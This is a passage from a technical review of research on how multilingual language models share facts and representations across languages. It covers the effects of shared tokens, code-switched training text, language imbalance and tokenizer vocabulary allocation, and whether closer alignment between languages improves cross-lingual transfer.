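Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in English. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, it was close to the level of the English-only model. For those with between 100,000 and 10 million, the model recalled in Persian about half of the facts it recalled in English. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the others. Of the 24 facts the model recalled about them in English, 6 transferred to Persian, which is 25 percent of a small sample. The more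 important limit was that the model recalled so few of these facts in English.

### Where recall fails in a finished model

A model may store a fact in a form usable in several languages and still fail to retrieve it. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for where this failure occurs in Llama-3.2-3B, using the logit lens on ten kinds of fact in English and five other languages. When the model answered correctly in a language other than English, the English answer usually appeared first, around layer 21 of 28, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it in the last few layers.

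In the main breakdown, the model answered 21.3 percent of prompts correctly. In 21.7 percent of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model failed to translate it. In the other 78.3 percent, the correct English answer never ranked first. These cases may include facts the model did not learn in English either, or answers the logit lens can't detect.

Poor translation alone did not explain the failures to convert. When the researchers asked the model to translate the answers directly, it got 56.1 percent right. They then subtracted its average hidden state on recall prompts from its average on translation prompts, and added the difference to its hidden states at layer 21 on new recall prompts. This raised the share of correct English answers that the model converted from 39.6 to 67.7 percent.

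Failures to recall began earlier. By layer 16, the English word for the kind of fact in question, such as *religion*, was the top prediction for 43 percent of English prompts but only 33 percent of non-English prompts. To strengthen this step, Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from prompts that included five worked examples and added the result at layer 3. Together, the two interventions improved accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. Putting the five examples in the prompt worked better than adding the averaged hidden state.

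Since neither intervention changes the weights, the model must have held much of the missing knowledge already. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar effect on ECLeKTic, a test of facts that appear in only one language edition of Wikipedia. Having models explore a question through other languages improved transfer by up to 21 percent, again without further training. Poor performance in a language therefore makes a model's knowledge look more divided by language than it is. Similarly, when accuracy rises between training checkpoints, the model could have learned new facts or become better at retrieving old ones.

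### Shared words, separate facts

Facts transfer poorly between languages even though models connect the meanings of words across languages early in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, compared how well 12 finished models translated names and recalled facts across 17 languages. Llama-3.1-8B could translate the subject or answer of 99 percent of facts between two languages, but it recalled only 60 percent in both. The 99 percent figure is generous because one correct translation out of four attempts was enough, and the facts tested include some that the model may not know in any language. Still, models rarely recalled a fact in both languages if they could translate neither name, so a connection between the names seems necessary but not sufficient. Adding the English name to a prompt in another language raised accuracy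 from 71 to 76 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 43 to 56 percent in the largest OLMo.

Learning to translate between languages does not always help a model use in one language what it learned in another. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models on two or more copies of English that had no tokens in common. The training data included examples of the same text in two copies, and the models soon translated between copies almost perfectly. With only two copies, however, this did not help the models use what they had learned from one copy to predict text in the other.

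Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured the effect on facts. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text, up to 1,000 times in each language, and fitted the equation

$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_A$ is accuracy in language *A*, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times that the fact appeared in each language. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of seeing a fact in the other language, relative to seeing it in the language of the test. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9 percent for English and Arabic in a 360-million-parameter model and 5.9 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy actually rises more slowly as a fact becomes more frequent, so these are rough averages.

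Between two copies of English with different tokens, the value was indistinguishable from zero, even in the larger model. The two sets of token vectors had a similar overall arrangement, but matching tokens did not have matching vectors, much as in separately trained models. When Gaber and colleagues gave both tokens in each matching pair the same vector at the start of training, the value rose to 78.6 percent.

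This helps explain why Blum and colleagues found so much more transfer. Their two languages shared every name and every answer, so a model could use the same vector for Luke Dunn in both from the start. In the copies of English, even the names had different tokens. Balanced content did not make up for this, since the value stayed near zero when both copies contained the same text apart from the invented facts.

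Shared words only partly solve the problem in real languages. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. The value of a fact in the other language rose from 0.9 to 12.6 percent in the smaller model. Their dictionary probably did not contain the invented names, in which case the names still looked different in the two languages. Differences in grammar may also explain some of the remaining gap.

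A small effect per mention is also consistent with the transfer that Oji and colleagues found for well-known subjects. If the 0.9 percent measured for Arabic applied to their Persian model, 196,000 English mentions would have the same effect as about 1,800 Persian ones, while 284 would have the effect of fewer than three. This is only an illustration, because most mentions of a person don't state the fact in question and the two studies used different models and tests. But it shows how transfer could be weak for each mention and still make some famous facts available in a language where the model has never read them.

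## Which features of the training text make languages share representations?

Models trained on two copies of English with separate tokens learned much the same structure twice and shared almost no facts between the copies. Real training text has more connections between languages, because some words have the same tokens in several languages and some documents mix languages. One language also usually supplies far more text than the rest. To find out which of these features matter, researchers train otherwise similar models and change one feature at a time.

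### Words that share tokens

Tokens shared by two languages could help a model connect the languages, or lead it to connect unrelated words. *Actor* means the same in English and Spanish, but *pie* is Spanish for "foot", and a tokenizer may use a single token for both meanings.

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, tested this with 24 small models. Each learned English and one other language from translated sentences, which the researchers had shuffled. To control which tokens the languages shared, they changed the ID numbers of the second language's tokens:

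$$x' = \begin{cases} x + N & \text{if the token is outside the shared set} \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*N* is the size of the original vocabulary. If *N* is 250,000 and *pie* is token 1,000, Spanish *pie* becomes token 251,000, and nothing in the model's input shows that the two words are spelled the same. The text still splits into the same pieces, and each piece is as frequent in its language as before.

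For every language pair, one model shared all the tokens that occur in both languages and one shared none. For two intermediate models, the researchers used XLM-R to rank the common tokens by how similar their meanings are in the two languages. One shared only the half with more similar meanings, and the other shared only the half with less similar meanings.

When the model shared all tokens or the top half, words with the same meaning in both languages, like *actor*, had more similar hidden states in a middle layer than words with different meanings, like *pie*. The difference was 1.3 to 5.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 when no tokens were shared. When the model shared only the bottom half, the order reversed for Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. Part of this effect is built in, because a shared token enters the network with the same vector in both languages.

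The researchers then trained the models further on English examples of two tasks and tested them in the other language. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) and answering a question about a passage (XQuAD). Each cell shows XNLI accuracy, followed by the XQuAD score, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Second language | No shared tokens | Bottom half | Top half | All |
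|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 42.7 / 7.5 | 74.6 / 51.6 | 74.0 / 48.6 | 74.6 / 52.8 |
| German | 35.0 / 5.1 | 69.3 / 41.8 | 70.0 / 45.3 | 69.4 / 45.1 |
| Turkish | 37.8 / 5.7 | 52.3 / 20.4 | 56.1 / 21.2 | 49.5 / 22.2 |
| Chinese | 36.4 / 2.7 | 55.9 / 14.2 | 60.4 / 23.6 | 63.3 / 26.1 |
| Arabic | 32.9 / 6.1 | 49.4 / 9.5 | 61.1 / 29.0 | 61.3 / 29.6 |
| Swahili | 33.8 / – | 43.5 / – | 49.3 / – | 48.2 / – |

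Most models without shared tokens transferred almost nothing, scoring close to the 33 percent that guessing gets on XNLI. They had learned the tasks, since their English scores were about as good as the other models'. Sharing only the half of the tokens with the least similar meanings was enough for Spanish and German but much less effective for Arabic. The half with the most similar meanings makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the text, so similarity of meaning seems to matter more than the number of shared tokens. For Chinese and Arabic, many tokens in this half are English words that appear in Chinese or Arabic text, so the effect of overlap comes partly from mixing languages.

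The evidence only partly supports the title's claim that false friends do no harm. The bottom half of a ranking probably still includes many words with related meanings, particularly in Spanish and German. In Turkish, adding the bottom half to the top half lowered XNLI accuracy from 56.1 to 49.5 percent. The comparison with no shared tokens is also more extreme than any realistic choice of tokenizer, because it gives the two languages different tokens even for digits. In earlier experiments with masked language models, overlap made little difference, so its importance may depend on the type of model.

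Gaber and colleagues measured how much sharing is necessary for facts to transfer between two copies of English by forcing matching tokens to share part of their vectors. When the tokens shared 20 percent of their vectors, seeing a fact in one copy was worth 8.6 percent as much as seeing it in the other, compared with 82.7 percent when they shared 50 percent. Matching vectors that were identical only at the start drifted apart during training, so sharing may not last unless it is enforced.

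Besides overlap, how much of the vocabulary each language gets could also matter. Von Rad and colleagues varied this share using seven tokenizers and 39 models.

### Documents that mix languages

Code-switching means switching between languages within a text. Suppose a model reads *The chat sleeps on the sofa*, with the French word for "cat" in an English sentence. It can predict *sleeps* more easily if *chat* produces a hidden state similar to the one for *cat*. Ordinary training on next-word prediction therefore favors similar representations of the two words.

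Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, replaced all documents that mixed English and Chinese with unmixed ones in the training data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The data had 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese ones. About half of the Chinese documents contained some English, but only 0.4 percent of the English documents contained Chinese. For a control model, they added the same replacement documents but removed unmixed ones instead of the mixed ones.

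| Training data | Chinese perplexity | MEXA | Accuracy on Chinese tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2 | 0.66 | 36.9% |
| Control | 40.5 | 0.66 | 37.9% |
| No code-switching | 66.0 | 0.43 | 32.8% |

The control shows that the new documents did not cause the decline. It doesn't rule out an effect of subject matter, since Chinese documents that contain names like *Microsoft* are probably more often about technology. The test text may also include Chinese passages with English words in them. The model was not trained on such passages, which may explain some of the rise in perplexity.

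Wang and colleagues then added artificial code-switching by replacing words in English documents with Chinese ones. Adding 100 million tokens of Chinese this way improved Chinese test results as much as adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text. However, the model predicted Chinese better after training on the ordinary text, with a perplexity of 29.0 compared with 38.5. Code-switching therefore seems to help the model use what it learned in English more than it helps it learn Chinese.

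Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a much smaller effect on alignment. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and German, Spanish or French, with and without bilingual documents, which made up about 2 percent of the data. To measure alignment, they checked how often the nearest vector in the other language was the correct translation:

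| Layer | Sentences, all data | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, all data | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |

Whole sentences stayed well aligned, but individual words became less aligned. Results on inference and reasoning tests hardly changed, but translation got much worse. The average BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations raised it to 20.2. Restoring the code-switched documents raised it only to 12.4, even though there were far more of them.

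When trained without bilingual documents, Shao and colleagues' English–German model answered in German only 44 percent of the time when asked to translate into German, and mostly repeated the English otherwise. The LMU model went through a similar copying phase, and its developers suspected that accidental translations in the web text had helped it learn to translate. Translations in the training data may therefore be particularly important for producing the requested language. EuroLLM's developers included such text deliberately.

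Several differences could explain why the two ablations disagree about alignment. English shares many more tokens with French than with Chinese, so Shao and colleagues' models could also connect the languages through shared tokens. Those models were also trained on equal amounts of text in each language. Finally, the filter targeted documents with substantial text in both languages, so isolated foreign words probably remained in the data.

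### Does the mixing have to make sense?

Two studies from autumn 2026 created code-switched text for models trained on about 100 million words or tokens. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models on equal parts English, Dutch and Chinese. They used a large language model to translate some of the words in one third of the text and about half of the sentences in another third, and left the last third monolingual.

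The researchers measured alignment by searching for each sentence's translation among 997 candidates. Some sentences are close to almost everything, so they adjusted the cosine $s_{ij}$ between sentences *i* and *j*:

$$c_{ij} = 2s_{ij} - r_i - r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the average cosine between sentence *i* and its ten nearest neighbors in the other language, and $r_j$ is the same for sentence *j*. This lowers the score of a sentence that is close to many others. The table shows how often the correct translation came first, averaged over the upper half of the network and eight training runs.

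| Training text | English–Dutch | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual documents | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| Words and sentences switched | 88.8% | 65.5% |
| Only words switched | 85.5% | 48.1% |
| Only sentences switched | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| Documents followed by their translation | 86.0% | 25.3% |
| "Word salad" | 76.2% | 4.2% |

In the word salad, random foreign words replaced words in the text or, in Chinese, appeared between them. This put the two languages side by side but didn't help at all. The foreign words have to fit the context, as the *chat* example suggests.

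English and Chinese were partly aligned even without code-switching. The correct Chinese translation of an English sentence had a median rank of 105 out of 997, compared with about 499 by chance. Code-switching moved the words that the researchers switched closer to their translations, and it moved words that never appeared in a foreign sentence about two thirds as much.

To test whether the alignment lasts, Rooryck and colleagues trained other models in stages, first for ten passes over the text with switched words, then for ten over the text with switched sentences, and finally for ten over the monolingual text. The alignment survived the last stage. The final English–Chinese score was 61.4 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for a model trained on the same documents in the same order without any switching. The last stage was only as long as each of the others, so it is unclear whether the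 alignment would survive much longer monolingual training, and the drift that Gaber and colleagues observed is a reason for caution.

Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, replaced about 10 percent of words using a bilingual dictionary and got quite different results for Dutch and Chinese. In the best of four versions for Dutch, the share of English sentences matched with the right translation rose from 13.9 to 30.5 percent. For Chinese, it fell from 5.6 percent to less than 3 percent in all four versions. In some Chinese models, translations became more similar, but so did unrelated words, so the average cosine similarity between translations alone would have suggested better alignment.

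Differences in grammar and script may make English and Chinese harder to mix, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Rooryck and colleagues' largest improvements were between Chinese and the other two languages. To stay within a competition's data limit, Huang and colleagues built their dictionary from a small collection of film subtitles, and they acknowledge that it was noisy. If enough of the translations were wrong, their text may have made little sense. Rooryck and colleagues used a language model, which could choose words to suit the context but also brought in knowledge of translation from outside the training data.

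### Does it help if one language dominates?

If a model trains on nine times as much English as French, it might represent French poorly, or it might be more likely to reuse what it has learned from English. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, first examined this with clones of English. Like Gaber and colleagues later, they gave each clone its own set of tokens. Their main models had 85 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens of books.

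They calculated how efficiently a model learned each clone:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\tilde t}{t}$$

where *t* is the number of tokens the model saw in that clone, and $\tilde t$ is the number that a model trained on that clone alone would need to predict it equally well. A value above 1 means that the other clone helped.

With equal amounts of both clones, the efficiency was 0.89, so training two separate models would have worked better. With a 90/10 split, the efficiency for the rarer clone was 2.08. The model was trained on 120 million tokens of that clone but predicted it as well as a model trained on about 250 million. The average cosine between the vectors of matching tokens was 0.02 in the balanced model and 0.28 in the unbalanced one. The cosine between the clones' gradients, which are the directions in which each clone's text pushes the weights, was also higher in the unbalanced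 model, at 0.53 compared with 0.07. This helps explain why training on one clone improved the other.

Gaber and colleagues always used equal amounts of their two copies, so their finding that the copies share almost no facts may not apply when one copy dominates.

The effect on representations disappeared when Schäfer and colleagues trained models on two real languages, English and French. With a 90/10 split in favor of English, the hidden states of translations were no more similar than in a balanced model. French still benefited from the imbalance, with an efficiency of 1.27 if the languages shared tokens and 1.05 if they didn't. Longer training increased the benefit of imbalance for clones but brought the efficiency for French below 1.

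Later studies tested more languages and larger models, but their main results concern performance and don't show that imbalance brings hidden states closer together. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with monolingual models in more than 300 experiments, using two, three or five languages and up to 100 billion tokens. A language benefited most from the others when it had only a small share of the data, and benefited less as the total amount of data grew. This could simply be because a model has more to gain from other languages when it has little text in the one being tested. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages. A large amount of English helped languages from many families, and a dominant language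 from the same family was not consistently better.

The text in two languages can differ in content as well as amount. In Blum and colleagues' models, language accounted for more of the variation in hidden states when the two languages tended to have different answers, while presenting some facts in both languages encouraged shared storage.

### What languages have in common without joint training

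All these experiments trained one model on two or more languages. Zhou and colleagues instead compared models that had each learned a single language, and found that they could match most sentences with their translations by rotating one model's representations. On one set of sentences, CKA similarity averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for randomly paired sentences, so the similarity was not just a result of using the same kind of network. CKA was higher for languages with similar syntax, such as English and French (0.81), than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64).

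The non-English models are also unlikely to have learned English, since the researchers found at most 0.1 percent English in their training text. The researchers also compared five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Average CKA was 0.71 for translations, compared with 0.18 for random pairs. The test with capital cities, which worked in the German model, also worked in French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, where rotated English hidden states made the intended capital more likely in at least 66 percent of cases.

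Some common structure therefore comes from the languages and the world they describe. Cats and dogs appear in similar contexts in English and French text, so both models learn to place the two animals near each other. But nothing determines which directions the models use. In a simplified example with two numbers per word, they might learn

$$\textit{cat} = (1,\,0), \quad \textit{dog} = (0.8,\,0.6), \qquad \textit{chat} = (0,\,1), \quad \textit{chien} = (-0.6,\,0.8)$$

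The vectors for *cat* and *dog* have a cosine of 0.8, and so do those for *chat* and *chien*. But the French vectors are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees, so *cat* is at right angles to *chat*, and *dog* to *chien*. Either orientation works equally well for predicting text in one language.

Zhou and colleagues needed about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair to find the right rotation. A jointly trained model has to find a common orientation during training. Shared tokens can help because they give both languages some of the same vectors. In the example, if *cat* and *chat* had the same vector, *chien* could keep its distance from *chat* only at the position of *dog* or its mirror image. With 768 numbers per word, as in Rooryck and colleagues' models, about 768 independent matches would fix the orientation. A real network is more complicated than a single rotation, but the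 example shows why a limited number of connections could align a whole vocabulary. Coherent code-switching can provide these connections even between languages that share few tokens.

Shared weights alone don't guarantee that two languages' representations will have a common orientation. Gaber and colleagues' models did not match the tokens of their two copies of English. Dufter and Schütze's much smaller models did align such copies, so shared weights may be enough under some conditions.

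### How strong are the causes?

In models with around 100 million parameters, shared tokens and coherent code-switching had the largest effects on real languages. Removing all shared tokens reduced transfer to near chance in most languages, and adding code-switching increased English–Chinese retrieval 12-fold. Language imbalance clearly affected representations only between cloned languages, where the cosine similarity between matching tokens still reached only 0.28.

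In models with more than a billion parameters, the best evidence is about mixed-language text, whose effect ranged from large for Chinese to small for European languages. Rooryck and colleagues found the same contrast in small models, where code-switching added 60 percentage points for English and Chinese but only 10 for English and Dutch. Shared tokens and mixed text may partly substitute for each other, so that removing one matters little when the other is plentiful. No experiment here varied both in the same model, and the experiments used different measures, so we can't rank the two effects exactly.

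The ranking could also depend on what the languages are supposed to share. Gaber and colleagues tried dictionary-based code-switching on their English–Arabic model. The value of seeing a fact in the other language rose only from 0.9 to 2.2 percent, far less than when they replaced the Arabic words with English ones throughout.

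## Do closer representations make a model better at transferring between languages?

Researchers often assume that cross-lingual alignment produces cross-lingual transfer. If *Le chat dort* and *The cat sleeps* have similar hidden states, whatever a model learns to do with the English sentence should also work on the French one. Holmström and colleagues found that the models whose languages mixed most, as measured by ILO, also tended to transfer best, which fits this assumption. But a correlation across models doesn't show that raising alignment in one model would improve its transfer. Testing that requires changing alignment, and experiments that do so have had much less encouraging results.

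### Board games in invented languages

In *mOthello*, an early test of this question, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained small models to read a list of moves in the board game Othello and predict the next legal one. The moves were written in invented languages, each describing the same games with its own tokens. "Atomic" languages use one token per move, "split" languages use one to three, and "compositional" languages name the row and column separately. Because every language describes the same board, a model could in principle use one representation of the board for all of them.

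To find out whether it did, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the board from the hidden states of games in one language, then applied it to games in another. Its accuracy is the share of the 64 squares that it gets right. Within one language, a probe of this kind reached 96.5 percent. Between languages, accuracy depended on the number of anchor tokens, which are tokens that stand for the same move in both languages:

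| Pair of languages | No anchor tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 53% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Atomic and split | 47% | 47% | 73% | 97% |
| Atomic and compositional | 51% | 59% | 67% | 97% |

Anchor tokens also worked indirectly. Two languages with no tokens in common reached 90 percent when each shared two tokens with a third language. In a model trained on 20 languages without anchor tokens, the languages formed clusters. Languages in the same cluster aligned well with each other but poorly with the rest, and the researchers couldn't control which languages ended up together.

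To test transfer, Hua and colleagues trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, which left the models room to improve. They then trained these models further on games with any opening, but in only one language. Accuracy in the other language fell, even with eight anchor tokens and well-aligned hidden states, which suggests that alignment is not enough for transfer.

Transfer appeared only when the models read moves in either language but always predicted them in a common set of output tokens. A plausible reason is that training on one language makes a model give the other language's tokens a low probability, even when its hidden states are aligned. Natural languages have no such common set, and their vocabularies are far larger than those of these invented languages, so it was unclear whether real language models would also have aligned representations without transfer.

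### Changing only the tokenizer

Von Rad and colleagues later ran a controlled test with real languages. They trained 23 monolingual and 16 bilingual models, each with about 1.1 billion parameters. Each bilingual model learned English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese in equal amounts, up to a total of 30 billion tokens. They took all the text from similarly filtered web collections and varied only the tokenizer.

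The researchers built seven tokenizers, each with about 64,000 tokens, from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. The two-language condition used a separate tokenizer for each pair. The number of languages affects the vocabulary allocation, or how many tokens serve each language. A tokenizer covering 419 languages has few tokens for Arabic, so it splits Arabic words into many small pieces. With the five-language tokenizer, the same number of tokens covered 20 to 48 percent more text, depending on the language.

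Fairer allocation brought the languages closer together in layers 0 to 8, according to MEXA, which measures how often a sentence's nearest match is its own translation. The difference between the 419-language and five-language tokenizers appeared after 2 to 5 billion tokens and lasted until the end of training. English and German first scored at least 0.90 at layer 13 with 419 languages, layer 12 with 20, layer 11 with five and layer 10 with two. In layers 9 to 15, alignment was already high with either tokenizer. The tokenizer therefore mainly affected how early in the network the languages came together.

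Extra vocabulary didn't always help. Alignment between English and Chinese fell when the tokenizer covered two languages instead of five. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters makes up most Chinese text, so additional tokens mostly stand for sequences of characters and contribute less.

The models with fairer tokenizers also predicted text better, and better models may align languages more closely for other reasons. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to 80 checkpoints to estimate the effect of allocation at equal prediction quality. About three quarters of the effect on alignment remained.

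### Alignment rose, but transfer did not

To measure transfer, von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with a monolingual one that had read the same amount of the tested language. After 11 billion German tokens, for example, the bilingual model has also read 11 billion English ones. The bilingual transfer score is the relative reduction in loss:

$$\mathrm{BTS} = \frac{L_{\text{mono}} - L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

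Here *L* is the loss on German text, measured in bits per byte because losses per token can't be compared across tokenizers. If the monolingual model's loss is 0.800 and the bilingual model's is 0.792, the score is 0.008/0.800, or 1 percent. If the bilingual model's loss is 0.808, the score is −1 percent, which means that English interfered with German.

The score is adapted from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who compared training lengths instead of losses:

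$$\mathrm{BTS}_{\text{tokens}} = \frac{2d - \sigma}{d}$$

where *d* is the number of tokens the monolingual model trained on and σ is the total number that the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss. If *d* is 42 billion and σ is 84 billion, the score is zero, because the bilingual model needed just as much text in the tested language. If σ is 63 billion, the score is 0.5. Longpre and colleagues calculated scores for pairs among 38 languages, measuring 80 pairs directly and estimating the rest. The average was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. But their tokenizer covered hundreds of languages, so poor vocabulary allocation could have caused some of that gap.

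The table shows the average scores that von Rad and colleagues found after about 11 billion tokens of the tested language:

| Languages covered by tokenizer | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

The tokenizers did not differ significantly in either direction (*p* = 0.42 and 0.07). With all four tokenizers, English helped French, made little difference to German, and harmed Arabic and Chinese, so unfair tokenizers can't be the whole reason for the gap between scripts. Script may not be the reason either, because two language pairs that share a script and two that don't are too few to separate its effect from other differences between the languages.

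During training, alignment generally rose, while transfer from English generally fell before leveling off at around 8 to 10 billion tokens. English may help most when a model has been trained on little of the other language.

A fair tokenizer can be useful even when the transfer score is near zero. It improved the monolingual and bilingual models alike, and the score excludes any improvement they share. On one test of factual recall, accuracy was an average of 7 percentage points higher with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one.

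The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on transfer. The confidence interval for each tokenizer extends almost half a percentage point in both directions, while average transfer from English was only −0.55 percent. The researchers trained each configuration only once. A fair tokenizer also improves the monolingual model, which may leave less for English to add and so hide a benefit of closer alignment.

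### Shared neurons for facts

Von Rad and colleagues also tested whether a model used the same neurons to recall a fact in the two languages. They chose facts that the model got right in both languages and whose answers are spelled differently in each, which excluded answers such as *Paris*. For each fact and language, they estimated how much every feed-forward neuron contributed to the answer and selected the 100 that contributed most.

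They then set these neurons to zero and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer fell. Some neurons support factual recall in general, so the researchers subtracted the damage from zeroing neurons selected for a different fact. The causal ablation transfer rate from language *s* to language *t* is

$$\mathrm{CTR}_{s \to t} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

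All four values measure damage to the answer in language *t*. The damage is $d_{\text{cross}}$ when the zeroed neurons come from language *s* and $d_{\text{own}}$ when they come from *t*. $b_{\text{cross}}$ and $b_{\text{own}}$ are the corresponding values when the neurons are for a different fact. Suppose zeroing the German neurons for a fact lowers the log probability of the German answer by 6, and zeroing the English neurons for the same fact lowers it by 5. If zeroing either the German or the English neurons for another fact lowers it by 4, the rate is (5 − 4)/(6 − 4), or 0.5. Zeroing the English neurons then does half as much fact-specific damage as zeroing the German ones.

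Replacing the 419-language tokenizer with the two-language ones raised the rate from 0.34 to 0.56 for French, from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic and from 0.51 to 0.61 for German. The rate for Chinese showed little systematic change. The subtraction is important because neurons for a different fact already lowered the log probability by 3 to 7, compared with at most 0.02 for random neurons. About half to two thirds of the allocation effect remained at equal model quality.

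The ratio can also rise even if the damage between languages doesn't increase. For German, both kinds of damage shrank with fairer tokenizers, but the damage from German neurons shrank more.

The closer alignment was probably not superficial, since the languages also came to rely more on the same neurons. But the test includes only facts that the model already knew in both languages, so it can't show whether the shared neurons helped the model learn a fact in German from English text.

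### Training a model to align its languages

Training can target alignment directly, whereas a tokenizer changes it indirectly. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained copies of XLM-R on translated sentences, with each copy seeing one of four language pairs, such as German and English. They tried every combination of three training objectives. The first pulled the vectors of translated sentences together and pushed those of unrelated sentences apart, the second did something similar with single tokens, and the third was ordinary masked-word prediction. They then trained the models on English examples of two tasks and tested them in nine other languages.

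The benefit depended on how much of the network the researchers changed in this last step. When they trained only a classifier on top of the frozen network, every model trained with the sentence objective scored 10 to 15 percentage points above the 72 percent baseline at classifying sentence topics. When they trained the whole network, the baseline rose to 88 percent and the same models scored within about a point of it. For identifying parts of speech with a frozen network, the largest gains came from masked-word prediction alone, without an alignment objective.

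Veitsman and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients of the alignment objectives with those of the tasks. The gradients for parts of speech were often nearly at right angles to the alignment gradients, or opposed to them, while those for topic classification were closer to them in direction. Aligning the representations of whole sentences may therefore do little for a task about individual words.

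Token alignment alone often reduced accuracy, by up to 20 points on topic classification. This is only weak evidence that alignment can harm transfer because, unlike the other objectives, token alignment did not reduce the distance between languages in layer 8.

Liu and Niehues (2025) report more favorable evidence in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 to label details in users' requests, alternating this with training that aligned the representations of translations in a middle layer. In 15 languages with no training examples of the task, the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, rose from 60.2 to 61.7 in Llama and from 53.5 to 55.3 in Qwen. Most of the gain was in the five languages the researchers had aligned with English, while the other ten improved by only 0.4 points on average.

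These gains did not closely follow alignment. The share of sentences correctly matched with their translations rose from 39 to 73 percent in Llama but stayed at about 21 percent in Qwen, which gained slightly more on the task. Either something else about the additional training helped Qwen, or averaging over many layers and languages hid a change in a few of them.

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly in English. When a model got the same question wrong in another language, its hidden states were less aligned with the English ones. In Llama 3.1, copying the middle-layer state from the English run into the other-language run often corrected the answer. Copying a state from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter worked less well, so the benefit didn't come from the letter alone.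 Llama could clearly use the English representation, but the copied state carries the result of a successful English run, so the experiment doesn't show that training for closer alignment would have the same effect.

### Why the correlation can still hold

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as transfer. Holmström and colleagues measured accuracy in other languages after training on English examples, but had no monolingual baseline. A model that knows Arabic well can therefore score highly even if English contributed nothing to its Arabic. OPT-6.7B, which trained mostly on English, got 91 percent of inference questions right in English but only 34 percent in Arabic, which is about chance. A model that has hardly learned Arabic has little Arabic representation to align with English, and is also unlikely to answer correctly in Arabic.

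Von Rad and colleagues' loss-based score removes this effect by subtracting what a monolingual model achieves. They also calculated a version based on task accuracy, but it varied considerably between checkpoints, and they reported it only for the 419-language tokenizer. So their experiment doesn't show whether the extra alignment would have improved the kind of transfer Holmström and colleagues measured.

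The correlation could also have a common cause. More varied training data could both make languages mix more and improve accuracy, as Holmström and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen3, for example, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, whereas OPT was trained on 180 billion mainly English tokens. Holmström and colleagues controlled for model size and family separately, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Controlling for family alone leaves size as a possible cause, because within most families the larger models had both higher ILO and better transfer.

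Model quality can raise the similarity of representations even where transfer is impossible. Zhou and colleagues found that separately trained monolingual models had more similar representations when they predicted text better, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between loss and CKA. Wang and colleagues' correlation between neuron overlap and transfer across BLOOM checkpoints has a similar weakness, because overlap and transfer can both increase simply as training continues.

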